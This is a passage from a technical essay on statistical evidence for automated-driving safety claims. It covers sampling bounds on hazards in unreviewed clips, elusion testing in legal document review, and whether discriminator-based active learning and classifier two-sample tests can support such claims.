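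*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) shows how much the verdict depends on whether a regulator presumes that a vehicle is safe or unsafe until the data show otherwise. In the paper's example, the limit is one severe outcome per 10 million scenarios, and a simulator runs 10 million. A vehicle exactly at the limit would have no severe outcome 37% of the time, so a perfect record does not prove that a vehicle is safe enough. It would have two or more 26% of the time, so two severe outcomes do not prove that a vehicle is unsafe. (Myers and Saigol give 18%, which is the probability of exactly two.) If the regulator presumes that vehicles are safe, a developer could pass by testing very little.

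### Counting hazards in a finite pool

The rule of three treats every draw as independent, as if each clip went back into the pool after review. In practice experts do not review the same clip twice. If $M$ of the $N$ clips are hazardous, the exact probability that a draw of $n$ different clips contains none of them is

$$P(\text{none found}) = \binom{N-M}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

The number of clips in the sample that aren't clean follows a hypergeometric distribution. The upper bound is the largest number $M$ of such clips in the pool for which the probability of a completely clean sample is still at least 5%. For 3,000 clean clips from a million, the bound is 996. The simpler formula gives 998, which is close because the experts reviewed such a small share of the pool.

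The size of the pool has almost no effect on the upper bound for the hazard rate, but it has a large effect on how many hazards that bound allows. With 3,000 clean reviews, at most 98 hazards could remain in a pool of 100,000 clips, and at most about 998,000 in a pool of a billion. A developer who keeps recording without reviewing more clips can therefore quote the same percentage each year while the number of possible hazards grows.

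Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a limit on how many labels experts could save by choosing clips more cleverly than at random. Their result covers any procedure that wrongly rules out $m$ or more hazards at most 5% of the time, wherever the hazards are, and almost always succeeds when there are none. On a hazard-free pool of $N$ clips, such a procedure must label at least about $0.95\,N/m$ clips on average, even if it uses each label to decide which clip to review next. Ruling out 1,000 or more hazards in a million clips therefore takes at least about 950 labels on average, compared with about 2,990 for a plain random draw. Larger savings require an assumption about where the hazards are, such as that a risk score ranks them near the top, and the claim then depends on that assumption.

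### When clips have unequal chances

Inverse-probability weighting extends the estimate to draws in which some clips were more likely to be selected than others. Each reviewed clip counts as $1/\pi_i$ clips, where $\pi_i$ is its inclusion probability. With $S$ the reviewed set and $y_i$ equal to 1 for a hazard and 0 otherwise, the estimated hazard rate of the pool is

$$\hat h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

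The estimate is correct on average because a hazardous clip with a 3% chance of selection enters the sum in 3% of draws and counts as about 33 hazards when it does, so it adds one hazard on average. The same is true of every other hazardous clip, as long as no clip's chance of selection, $\pi_i$, is zero.

In the earlier design, experts review 1,500 of the 50,000 clips showing pedestrians at junctions and 1,500 of the other 950,000. Each reviewed junction clip therefore represents 33.3 clips, and each of the others represents 633. If the experts find six hazards at junctions and one elsewhere, the estimate is 6 × 33.3 + 633 = 833 hazards, or 0.083% of the million clips. Without weights, seven hazards in 3,000 clips would give an estimate of 0.23%, nearly three times as high.

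Weights do not help when the experts find nothing, because every term in the sum is then zero. An upper bound is still possible. If $\pi_{\min}$ is the lowest inclusion probability in the pool and the procedure selects clips independently, it misses all of $M$ hazards with probability at most $(1-\pi_{\min})^M$. A clean sample therefore gives the bound

$$M \lesssim \frac{3}{\pi_{\min}}.$$

For the uniform draw, $\pi_{\min}$ is 0.3% and the bound is about 1,000 hazards, as before. For the junction design, $\pi_{\min}$ is 0.16%, so up to about 1,900 hazards could remain even though the experts reviewed the same number of clips. If only clips that set off a trigger can be reviewed, $\pi_{\min}$ is zero and there is no bound.

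Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no amount of extra labelling inside the selected group can fix this. Two pools can have identical labels on every clip that the trigger selects, while all the other clips are harmless in one pool and hazardous in the other. Reviewers see the same thing in both cases, so any method that is valid for both pools must allow for every unselected clip being a hazard. No number of unlabelled recordings helps either, because they look the same in both cases.

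### Differences that nobody recorded

Suppose 1,000 clips are hazardous because low sun hits a scratched windscreen, and no data field records scratches. A developer who tries to build a representative sample by matching road type, weather and speed can miss all of these clips, since none of those variables identifies them. A random draw gives every clip the same 0.3% chance of selection, so it will include three of these clips on average and none only 5% of the time. The same odds apply to any other 1,000 clips, even if what they have in common is something nobody has thought of.

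This works because the draw is the only source of chance in the argument. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, treat the items in a population as fixed and only the order of observation as random, and they make no assumption about how the items are distributed. The developer therefore doesn't need a model of traffic, a list of relevant features or any evidence that the reviewed clips resemble the others. A particular sample may well differ from the remainder by bad luck, but the 5% error rate allows for this.

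### How a random draw goes wrong

The protection depends on how the developer drew the sample. One common shortcut is to select whole drives. Suppose the million clips come from 10,000 drives of 100 clips each, and the developer draws 30 drives at random and has experts review every clip in them. That is again 3,000 clips, and every clip in the pool again had a 0.3% chance of selection. But hazards may fill a whole drive, for instance on a flooded road. Finding no hazards in 30 drives only shows that fewer than about 9.5% of drives are hazardous throughout, so about 95,000 hazardous clips could remain instead of 1,000.

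EDRM (2015), in sampling guidance for lawyers, calls a selection random if every member of the population is equally likely to be selected. The flooded drives show that equal probability is not enough for the rule of three, because the draw must also pick the clips separately. If it does, the bound for the pool holds even when hazards cluster, because the finite-pool formula does not depend on which clips came from the same drive.

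Duplicates of routine clips can make hazards look rarer than they are. If 400,000 of the million entries are such duplicates, the sample still gives a valid upper bound of 996 hazards among the entries. But the hazard rate among the 600,000 distinct clips could be 0.17% instead of 0.1%. Removing duplicates before drawing the sample avoids this problem. Removing them afterwards is riskier, because the labels are already known when someone decides which clips count.

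Unreadable files are probably the most dangerous of these problems, because a crash can damage its own recording. Suppose 5% of files will not open, including 150 of the 3,000 in the sample, and the developer leaves these out. The other 2,850 clean clips limit the hazards among the 950,000 readable files to about 1,000, but provide no limit for the 50,000 unreadable ones. Replacing each bad file with another random clip does not help, because the replacements are all readable. A cautious developer could count the 150 as hazards, which raises the bound on the hazard rate to about 5.7%, or try to recover them from a backup.

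### From the pool to future driving

A claim about future driving depends on two selections. Driving habits, routes and recording equipment determine which scenarios enter the pool, and then a random number generator determines which ones the experts review. The 0.1% bound accounts for only the second selection.

The claim is about the operational distribution $Op(x)$, not the pool. The probability of failure per scenario, $\theta$, is the long-run proportion of failures among scenarios drawn independently from $Op$. Zhao and colleagues let "failure" mean any safety event the assessor cares about, so $\theta$ is the future hazard rate if $I(x)$ marks hazardous situations.

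To use the definition, they divide driving into categories:

$$\theta = \sum_i \theta_i\,Op_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the failure probability within category $i$ and $Op_i$ is that category's share of future driving. This allows a developer to correct a pool with the wrong mix. Suppose that 70% of the pool is motorway driving with a hazard rate of 0.02%, and 30% is city driving with a rate of 0.2%. The rate in the pool is 0.074%. For customers who spend 60% of their time in cities, it would be 0.128%.

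If the clips within a category also come from the wrong distribution, Zhao and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which weights each result by how common the scenario is in operation relative to how often the test procedure chose it. Inverse-probability weighting does much the same within a pool. Myers and Saigol avoid these weights by drawing scenarios within each category in their real-world proportions, while allowing any number of tests per category. Both methods require knowing the real-world proportions. If the recording fleet had newer cars than the customers do, reweighting by road type will not correct for having too few scratched windscreens in the recordings.

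The sum also shows why coverage does not measure residual risk. A coverage score contains neither $\theta_i$ nor $Op_i$. Suppose experts review 300 random clips from each of ten categories and find no hazards, so coverage is 100%. If each category makes up a tenth of future driving, the upper bound on the overall hazard rate is 0.1%. If one category makes up 60%, the labels and coverage are the same but the bound is 0.6%, because hazards in that category would matter far more and the experts reviewed only 300 clips from it.

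Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that counting the faults testers find can mislead. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing many of these would improve the fault count more than the software's safety.

The operational distribution can also change after the review, for example because of new roads or roadworks, as Zhao and colleagues note. They also caution that the usual formulas assume events are independent, which may not be true of real driving. If 50 cars recorded the entire pool, 3,000 separately drawn clips are a sound sample of the pool but provide much less information about other cars than 3,000 independent trips would. The bound on future driving therefore needs evidence about who recorded the pool, where and when, which the experts' labels don't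 provide.

### The same problem in legal document review

Lawyers have argued for years about how to check documents that nobody has read. In a lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant email from a collection of hundreds of thousands. Search terms or a trained classifier pick out the documents likely to be relevant for people to review, and the rest go unread.

The share of unreviewed documents that are relevant is called elusion. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define it as

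$$\text{elusion} = \frac{FN}{FN+TN},$$

where $FN$ is the number of relevant documents that the review left out and $TN$ the number of irrelevant ones. With hazards in place of relevant documents, this is the hazard rate of the remainder. An elusion test estimates it by having people read a random sample of the unreviewed documents.

The customary sample has about 2,400 documents. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, describe an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399, which is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The standard formula, $1.96^2 \times 0.25 / 0.02^2$, gives 2,401. It assumes the worst case, in which half of the documents are relevant, so it overstates the margin of error when relevant documents are rare. In a set of 600,000 documents, 2 percentage points is 12,000 documents, but if none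 of the 2,399 sampled is relevant, the upper bound is 0.125%, or about 750 documents. A sample of 2,399 isn't a bad choice, but it doesn't suit every target.

A patent dispute in Illinois, reported in FindLaw's *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, shows how easily people misread an elusion test. In 2023 Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of 590,706 unreviewed documents and found two relevant ones. One further search then found 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. The special master, a specialist the court had appointed to settle such disputes, doubted the test because of this. But the unreviewed set had by then grown to 662,502 documents, and the special master calculated from the sample's elusion rate that about 530 relevant ones remained.

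The arithmetic doesn't support that doubt. A random sample of 2,397 from 590,706 documents would miss all of any given 28 relevant documents about 89% of the time. The two relevant documents in the sample also imply about 490 in the whole set, far more than 28. The test had indicated that hundreds of relevant documents were left, and a search found some of them.

The special master's better objection was that the unreviewed set contained many emails from outside the relevant period. Adding irrelevant documents lowers the elusion rate without removing any relevant ones. A developer could likewise lower a hazard rate by adding clips of parked cars to the pool.

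Low elusion also does not imply that the original search worked well. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can lead lawyers to overestimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. Suppose experts review the 3,000 clips with the highest risk scores and find 60 hazards, then review 3,000 random clips from the rest and find none. Up to 993 hazards could remain, so the first review may have found anywhere from 6% to 100% of the hazards.

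### Repeating the test until it passes

The strictest elusion test, "accept on zero", passes a review only if the sample contains no relevant document. It needs few labels, but many good reviews fail it. Dimm (2017), in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, calculates that a version designed to reject reviews with recall below 70% is more likely to fail a review than pass it unless the review's recall is above 94%. Requiring a clean sample of 3,000 clips has the same weakness. A pool with 500 hazards, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time, and a pool would need fewer than about 230 to pass more often than not.

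A team that fails, perhaps with a perfectly good review, naturally wants to try again. According to Lewis and colleagues, lawyers often use the failed sample as training data, continue the review and then draw a new sample, until one passes. Each test may be valid on its own, but the team stops at the first favourable result, which may be favourable only by luck. If the true rate stays at the limit and each test has a 5% chance of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one of ten independent tests passes is

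$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

If the improvements between attempts are real, the risk is smaller. But the final clean sample can't show whether the review got better or the team got lucky. A developer could make the same mistake without any retraining, by reviewing random clips until 3,000 in a row are harmless. At a hazard rate of 0.1%, that takes about 19,000 reviews on average. Any large pool with a modest hazard rate will eventually pass.

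### Valid ways to look more than once

The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error among the attempts before starting. Ten attempts with an error rate of 0.5% each have a total error rate of at most 5%. Each attempt then needs about 5,300 clean clips, instead of 3,000, to support a bound of 0.1%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that every attempt needs fresh labels. Once a team has used a sample to improve its filter, it cannot use the same sample to certify the new filter. Even if the team learns only that a test failed, it has learned something about what the filter misses.

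Dimm proposes testing for recall of about 75% in stages. Reviewers first find 25 relevant documents by random sampling. The production passes if it included at least 24 of them and fails if it included 14 or fewer. Otherwise the sample grows to 50, 100, 200 and at most 400 relevant documents, with new pass and fail limits at each stage. Over all stages, the probability of passing a production with recall below 70% is at most 2.5%, as is the probability of failing one with recall above 80%. When recall is 90%, the test needs about 50 relevant documents on average instead of 400.

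Lewis and colleagues instead draw a random set of relevant documents before the review and stop when the review has found a preset number of them. To be 95% confident that the review has found at least 80% of all relevant documents, they need it to find all of a set of 14, or 45 of a set of 50. Both methods are hard to apply to rare hazards because they start from positive cases found by random sampling. At one hazard per 10,000 clips, finding 14 would mean reviewing about 140,000 clips.

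Confidence sequences suit the driving example better. An ordinary bound is valid for one sample size chosen beforehand, whereas a confidence sequence gives a bound after every label, and all of these bounds hold together with 95% confidence. The developer can look at the result after each clip and stop or continue for any reason. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas construct one by spreading an initial weight over all possible numbers of hazards and updating the weights after each label by Bayes' rule. A number stays in the range as long as

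$$\frac{\text{initial weight of } M}{\text{current weight of } M} < \frac{1}{0.05} = 20.$$

The guarantee holds for any initial weights, as long as the developer chooses them without looking at the data and gives every possible number of hazards some weight. A poor choice only makes the range wider. If all numbers of hazards start with equal weight, 3,000 clean clips give an upper bound of about 0.37%. If the initial weights favour low rates, with an average of about one hazard per 1,000 clips, the bound is about 0.15%. With those weights, the developer would need about 4,750 clean clips to reach a bound of 0.1%, compared with 3,000 for a single test of fixed size, but could check the result at any point.

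## How a classifier compares reviewed with unreviewed scenarios

The bounds for random samples don't help a developer who picked the reviewed clips with triggers, risk scores or a model. That developer might instead train a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell reviewed scenarios from unreviewed ones. If it does no better than chance, that classifier can't distinguish the two sets, though another might.

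Researchers use discriminators both to choose what to label next and to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. The score means something different in each case because active learning applies the discriminator to the clips it was trained on, while a statistical test evaluates it on held-out clips.

### Discriminative Active Learning

A labelled set is most useful for training if it looks like the pool it came from. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Discriminative Active Learning*, turned this idea into a method. If a classifier can easily recognise an item as unlabelled, the item must differ from the labelled ones, so its label is probably informative. For driving clips, the steps would be:

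1. Represent each clip as a list of numbers.
2. Train a discriminator on these lists, with "reviewed" and "unreviewed" as the two classes.
3. Pick the unreviewed clips to which the discriminator gives the highest probability of being unreviewed.
4. Count these clips as reviewed, although no expert has watched them yet, then retrain the discriminator and pick again.
5. After 10 to 20 such rounds, send the whole batch to the experts. Retrain the main model on the enlarged set of labels and start again.

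The discriminator can continue without the experts' answers because it uses only whether a clip is in the reviewed set. Picking the batch in small rounds makes it more varied. If the developer picked the whole batch at once, the top of the ranking might be hundreds of nearly identical clips.

The lists of numbers usually come from an inner layer of the main model, which has already learned from the existing labels. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz found that the method did much worse when the discriminator used the original images instead.

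### A reviewed set without night-time roundabouts

Suppose experts have reviewed 1,000 of the 11,000 clips in a pool, and none of the reviewed clips shows a roundabout at night. In this simplified example, each clip's representation has only two numbers, which record whether it is dark and whether there is a roundabout.

| Kind of clip | Reviewed | Unreviewed | Share unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
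| Day, no roundabout | 600 | 6,000 | 90.9% |
| Day, roundabout | 120 | 1,000 | 89.3% |
| Night, no roundabout | 280 | 2,600 | 90.3% |
| Night, roundabout | 0 | 400 | 100% |

A developer who checked darkness and roundabouts separately would see little difference between the reviewed and unreviewed scenarios. Night clips make up 28% of the reviewed set and 30% of the remainder, and roundabouts make up 12% and 14%. A classifier that combines the two features can learn that night-time roundabouts are always unreviewed, so it puts them at the top of the ranking.

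If the developer picks 100 clips at once, all 100 will be night-time roundabouts. Experts will then have reviewed 25% of the night-time roundabouts but only about 9% of the other clips. If the developer picks ten clips at a time, the discriminator ranks night-time roundabouts highest for four rounds. By then 40 of the 400 count as reviewed, so their unreviewed share has fallen to 90%, and the other 60 picks go to ordinary clips.

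The method therefore stops favouring a kind of clip once experts have reviewed about the same share of that kind as of the other clips. This helps build a representative training set, but it doesn't find many hazards. If four of the 400 night-time roundabouts are hazardous and look like the rest in the representation, the chance that none of them is among the 40 reviewed is about two in three.

### What the original experiments measured

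Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz tested the method on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Each competing method started with the same random batch of labelled images and chose further batches to label. After each batch, the researchers trained an image classifier on all the images labelled so far and measured its accuracy on test images. They averaged the results over 20 runs per method.

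Methods that pick the images the classifier is least certain about did best with batches of 10 or 100 images. With batches of thousands on CIFAR-10, all the methods performed about equally well and clearly beat random selection. Discriminative Active Learning ranked the MNIST images in a completely different order from the uncertainty methods, so the methods did not reach similar accuracy by choosing the same images.

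These results measure the accuracy of a photo classifier, and they are evidence that the method chooses useful training data. They do not measure how many items of a particular kind remain unlabelled, and they give no upper bound on a hazard rate or any other quantity. They are therefore poor support for a developer's safety claim.

The discriminator's accuracy doesn't help with this comparison either. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz write that they are "not solving the binary classification problem with generalization in mind". They fit the discriminator to the same items that it then ranks, and a large network can often memorise exactly which of them have labels. To prevent this, they stop training early, at 98% training accuracy when the unlabelled pool is ten times the size of the labelled set. Unlabelled items with many labelled neighbours are the hardest to fit, so when training stops, the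 discriminator still gives them a lower probability of being unlabelled and is less likely to pick them.

This is a sensible way to rank items, but 98% accuracy doesn't mean the two sets differ. With ten unlabelled items for each labelled one, a classifier that always outputs "unlabelled" is right 91% of the time. In the running example, with 997,000 unreviewed clips and 3,000 reviewed ones, it would be right 99.7% of the time, even though the developer drew the reviewed clips at random.

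### Variational adversarial active learning

In *Variational Adversarial Active Learning*, Sinha, Ebrahimi and Darrell (2019) proposed training two networks against each other. The first, a variational autoencoder, compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called its representation, and reconstructs the image from them. The second, a discriminator, learns to tell from the representation whether an image has a label, while the autoencoder learns to make the discriminator mistake unlabelled images for labelled ones. The next batch to be labelled consists of the images that the discriminator rates most likely to be unlabelled.

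Sinha and colleagues tested this on two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K, where the task was to assign every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. On Cityscapes, the main model needed 743 labelled images to reach a given quality with their method, compared with 960 with random selection. In a test similar to the roundabout example, they left 10 or 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 image classes out of the initial labels, and their method again did better than random selection. In both cases, they measured the quality of the trained model.

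The representation was essential. Without the autoencoder, the discriminator received the raw images and only memorised them, and the results were the worst of any version. With an autoencoder that was not trained against the discriminator, the results were similar to random selection or worse.

The autoencoder's training makes labelled and unlabelled images look alike. If a discriminator can't tell them apart, that may only show that the training worked, and the images themselves may still differ.

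### What later studies found

The early advantages over random selection were not reliable. In *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020) compared Sinha and colleagues' adversarial method and several others with a carefully tuned random baseline, training 25 models for each method. None was significantly better than random selection. On CIFAR-100 with 20% of the images labelled, random selection reached 35.72% accuracy and the adversarial method 35.59%. Accuracy across repeated runs of the same method had a standard deviation of 1 to 2.5 percentage points, so a small improvement in a single experiment could easily be due to chance. The study did not test Discriminative Active Learning.

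*Active Learning Over Multiple Domains in Natural Language Tasks* (2022) describes a variant that trains the discriminator to tell examples of the target task from other examples, then picks the other examples that look most like the target. A carmaker could use this to find test-track clips that resemble customers' driving. *ADROIT* (2025) again trains an autoencoder against a discriminator, but also uses the class labels to shape the representation.

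Discriminative Active Learning did poorly in the most relevant recent test for hazards. *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (Zaher, Buisson and Joly, 2026) simulated a user searching for a rare class of images, with classes that made up 1% of the collection on average. The user started with one example of the class and five other images, then labelled ten images in each of 25 rounds. Discriminative Active Learning found 3.2% of the class, random selection found 3.6%, and picking the images the classifier was least certain about found 61%.

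Zaher and colleagues explain that methods that imitate the pool mostly select common items, because the pool mostly consists of them. The test was hard for Discriminative Active Learning, which already trailed the uncertainty methods at batches of ten in the original experiments. But the explanation also applies to large batches, because a perfectly representative batch would contain about as few hazards as a random draw.

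In *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools*, Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth (2026) learned representations without labels from pools with increasing numbers of irrelevant images. The resulting classifiers became less accurate as the number of irrelevant images grew, even when the pool used for choosing labels was balanced. They used a different selection method, but a discriminator depends on the representation in the same way. Driving recordings contain many details unrelated to danger, so a representation learned from raw footage may describe the weather and the buildings well but the position of a child badly. Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth propose regularly updating the representation with the labels collected so far.

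### The classifier two-sample test

To test whether two sets of clips differ, a developer needs to score the discriminator on clips it was not trained on. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a procedure in which the developer takes equal numbers of clips from each set, shuffles them and splits them into a training part and a held-out part. The developer then trains the discriminator on the training part, measures its accuracy on the held-out part, and calculates how likely an accuracy at least that high would be if both sets came from the same distribution.

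| Method | Purpose | Clips used to score | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative Active Learning | Choose what to label | Those used in training | Fixed while a batch is being filled |
| Variational adversarial active learning | Choose what to label | Those used in training | Trained to make the sets look alike |
| Classifier two-sample test | Detect a difference | Held-out clips | Fixed before scoring |

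If there is no difference, each answer on a held-out clip is as good as a coin toss. For $n$ held-out clips, the accuracy then approximately follows a normal distribution,

$$\mathcal{N}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{1}{4n}\right).$$

In the running example, the developer could train a classifier to tell the 3,000 reviewed clips from 3,000 random unreviewed ones. Half of the 6,000 clips would be used for training and the other 3,000 for testing. An accuracy above 51.5% on the test clips would be evidence of a difference at the 5% level, because a correct random draw would produce such a score only about one time in twenty. A much higher score would suggest that something had gone wrong with the draw.

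Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give an approximate formula for the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real difference. If the discriminator's true accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2}+\epsilon$, the power at the 5% level is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - 0.82}{\sqrt{1/4-\epsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula involves a trade-off. A flexible discriminator can find subtler patterns, which raises $\epsilon$, but it needs more training clips, which leaves fewer for the held-out part.

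In the roundabout example, a discriminator could label every night-time roundabout "unreviewed" and everything else "reviewed". It would correctly classify all of the reviewed clips and 4% of the unreviewed ones, or 52% overall with equal numbers of each. No discriminator could do better with these two numbers. With 500 clips of each set held out, the test has only about a 35% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that to 80% would take about 3,900 held-out clips in total. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) similarly criticizes tests based on accuracy because they can't use the whole sample for scoring and lose information by only counting right and wrong answers.

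A classifier normally labels a scenario "unreviewed" if it gives that label a probability above 50%, but a different cut-off can make it much easier to detect a difference between the groups. In *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, Michel and Näf (2020) simulated two samples of 10,000 that were identical except for a distinct subgroup making up 1% of one sample. Their classifier detected no difference with a cut-off of 50% (p = 0.65). When they raised the cut-off to 70%, it flagged 75 items in the sample with the subgroup and 13 in the other, which is strong evidence of a difference (p = 0.0009).

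The same approach would work for the roundabouts. A higher cut-off could flag only night-time roundabouts, which would be about 20 of the 500 unreviewed clips and none of the 500 reviewed ones. If the sets did not differ, the chance that all 20 flagged clips would be unreviewed would be less than one in a million. The developer must choose the cut-off before looking at the held-out results, or use a method that accounts for searching over cut-offs, such as Michel and Näf's. Alternatively, the developer can use the whole ranking instead of a cut-off, as *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) does with a rank-sum statistic.

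A detected difference may have nothing to do with driving. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried to distinguish real photographs from computer-generated ones. Tests on raw pixels were almost always right, however good the pictures looked, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns. They then switched to features from a network trained on natural photographs, so that the comparison would depend on how natural the images looked. Similarly, if a review tool saves clips with different video compression, a discriminator could separate reviewed from unreviewed clips perfectly even though the traffic in them is the same, so it is worth watching the most confidently scored clips before drawing any conclusion.

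### Total variation distance and H-divergence

Let $P$ be the distribution of the reviewed clips and $Q$ that of the unreviewed ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event $A$:

$$TV(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

An event can be any property of a clip. In the roundabout example, "a roundabout at night" has probability 0 among the reviewed clips and 0.04 among the unreviewed ones. No other event has a larger difference in probability, so the distance is 0.04.

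The distance determines how well the best possible discriminator can do. Suppose a discriminator answers "unreviewed" whenever a clip belongs to $A$. With equal numbers from each set, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}Q(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1-P(A)\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(Q(A)-P(A)\bigr).$$

The best choice of $A$ makes the difference in the last bracket as large as possible, so the highest achievable accuracy is

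$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,TV(P,Q).$$

For the roundabouts this is 52%, as before. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) states the same result in terms of error and calls it folklore. The result holds only for classes of equal size. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) gives a version for classes of unequal size, where the best accuracy also depends on those sizes. In the running example, this version gives a best accuracy of 99.7% even when the two distributions are identical, so a developer should balance the classes before interpreting an accuracy.

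A real discriminator may do worse than the best possible one. Michel and Näf show that, apart from sampling error, the shares of reviewed and unreviewed clips it classifies correctly, added together minus 1, can never exceed the total variation distance. They also note that reducing the data to fewer numbers can shrink this distance but not increase it. A discriminator's score is therefore a lower limit on how different the clips are, and how far it falls below the true distance depends on the discriminator and the representation.

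The H-divergence applies the same idea to a limited family of classifiers, written $\mathcal{H}$. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, define it as

$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) = 2\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \bigl|P[h(x)=1] - Q[h(x)=1]\bigr|.$$

If the family contains every possible classifier, the H-divergence is twice the total variation distance, or 0.08 for the roundabouts. If the family contains only classifiers that use darkness or roundabouts but not both, the largest difference is 2 percentage points, so the H-divergence is 0.04. In practice, people estimate the H-divergence as $2(1-2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the error of a trained discriminator on held-out data.

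*A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* (2023) classifies both active learning methods described above as H-divergence methods. Shui, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Active Learning*, argue that H-divergence is a poor guide to how varied a batch is. Suppose half of a pool is city driving and half is motorway driving. One batch covers a narrow tenth of each, and another covers a narrow fifth of the city driving and no motorways. Both cover a tenth of the pool, so with unrestricted classifiers both are equally far from it, although the first batch is more varied. Shui and colleagues make the point with classifiers that use a single threshold, for which the two scores in their example differ. They prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. By this measure, the city-only batch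 is farther from the pool because half of its weight would have to move to motorways.

Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz justify their method with a theorem about classifiers that learn from one distribution and then work on another. In the form that Ganin and colleagues give, with high probability and leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow,

$$\text{error on unreviewed} \;\le\; \text{error on reviewed} + d_{\mathcal{H}} + \beta.$$

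The last term, $\beta$, is at least the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family could achieve on both sets. It is small only if one classifier works well on both reviewed and unreviewed clips. A discriminator can help estimate $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ but not $\beta$, because $\beta$ depends on the true labels of clips that no expert has watched.

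## Does failing to tell them apart show that the rest is safe?

Suppose a discriminator scores no better than chance on held-out clips. The developer might then argue as follows:

1. The discriminator can't tell reviewed clips from unreviewed ones.
2. So the two sets have nearly the same distribution of recorded features.
3. So they have nearly the same hazard rate.
4. Experts found a low hazard rate in the reviewed set, so the rate in the unreviewed set is also low.

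The argument is attractive because it needs no new labels and doesn't depend on how anyone chose the reviewed clips. They could be chosen by triggers, risk scores or hunches, as long as the reviewed and unreviewed clips end up looking alike. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz make a claim close to the argument's second step, though only about training data, when they write that a labelled set has successfully represented the distribution if it is indistinguishable from the unlabelled pool.

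No vehicle safety case in the research literature seems to rely on this argument, although companies do not publish all their safety cases. The closest published work measures how representative a set of test scenarios is. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) sorts scenarios by weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed, with two levels of each, which gives 32 categories. It then computes the total variation distance between the test scenarios and the driving the vehicle will do. The result is an interval because the developer knows the future driving only from limited samples.

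They draw no conclusions about hazard rates, and it would be hard to do so. In their illustration, a distance of 0.05 means that the two distributions can differ by up to 5 percentage points on any group of conditions. If the hazard of interest occurs in one clip in 10,000, 5 percentage points is 500 times the hazard rate.

### From a chance score to matching distributions

A discriminator can score at chance because the sets are alike, because the classifier is weak or because the test is too small. The review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) notes that the power of a classifier-based test depends heavily on the classifier.

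A discriminator's score gives only a lower limit on the total variation distance. At chance that limit is zero, which rules nothing out, because the distance between any two distributions is at least zero. Michel and Näf also repeat a point made by Jerome Friedman, the statistician who proposed using classifiers to compare samples. Two real samples almost never come from exactly the same distribution, so a flexible enough classifier with enough data will always find a difference. A chance score may therefore depend more on the size of the test than on the clips.

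The developer needs an upper limit on the difference. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that nobody can accurately estimate the total variation distance between arbitrary distributions from finite samples. They do give an upper limit for the H-divergence, which counts only differences that a restricted family of classifiers can pick up. With $m$ clips from each set and a family of complexity $d$ (its "VC dimension"), the true divergence exceeds the measured one by at most

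$$4\sqrt{\frac{d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

For linear classifiers that use ten features, $d$ is 11. With 3,000 clips from each set and 95% confidence, the formula gives 0.73. Even if the measured divergence were zero, the two sets could still differ by 36 percentage points in how often they contain some kind of clip that a linear rule can pick out. Reducing that gap to 0.1 percentage points would take about a billion clips from each set. The formula covers the worst case, so the real difference is probably much smaller, but the developer can't give a figure for it in a safety case.

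### A perfect hazard spotter that scores 0.50005

Suppose 100 of a million unreviewed clips are hazardous. The reviewed set contains no hazards, and the two sets are otherwise alike. Suppose also that the developer has an unrealistically good discriminator, which assigns a high score to every hazardous clip and the same low score to all others.

A common measure for discriminators is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random unreviewed clip gets a higher score than a random reviewed one, with ties counting as half. The unreviewed clip is hazardous with probability 0.0001 and then always wins. Otherwise the two clips tie. The AUC is therefore

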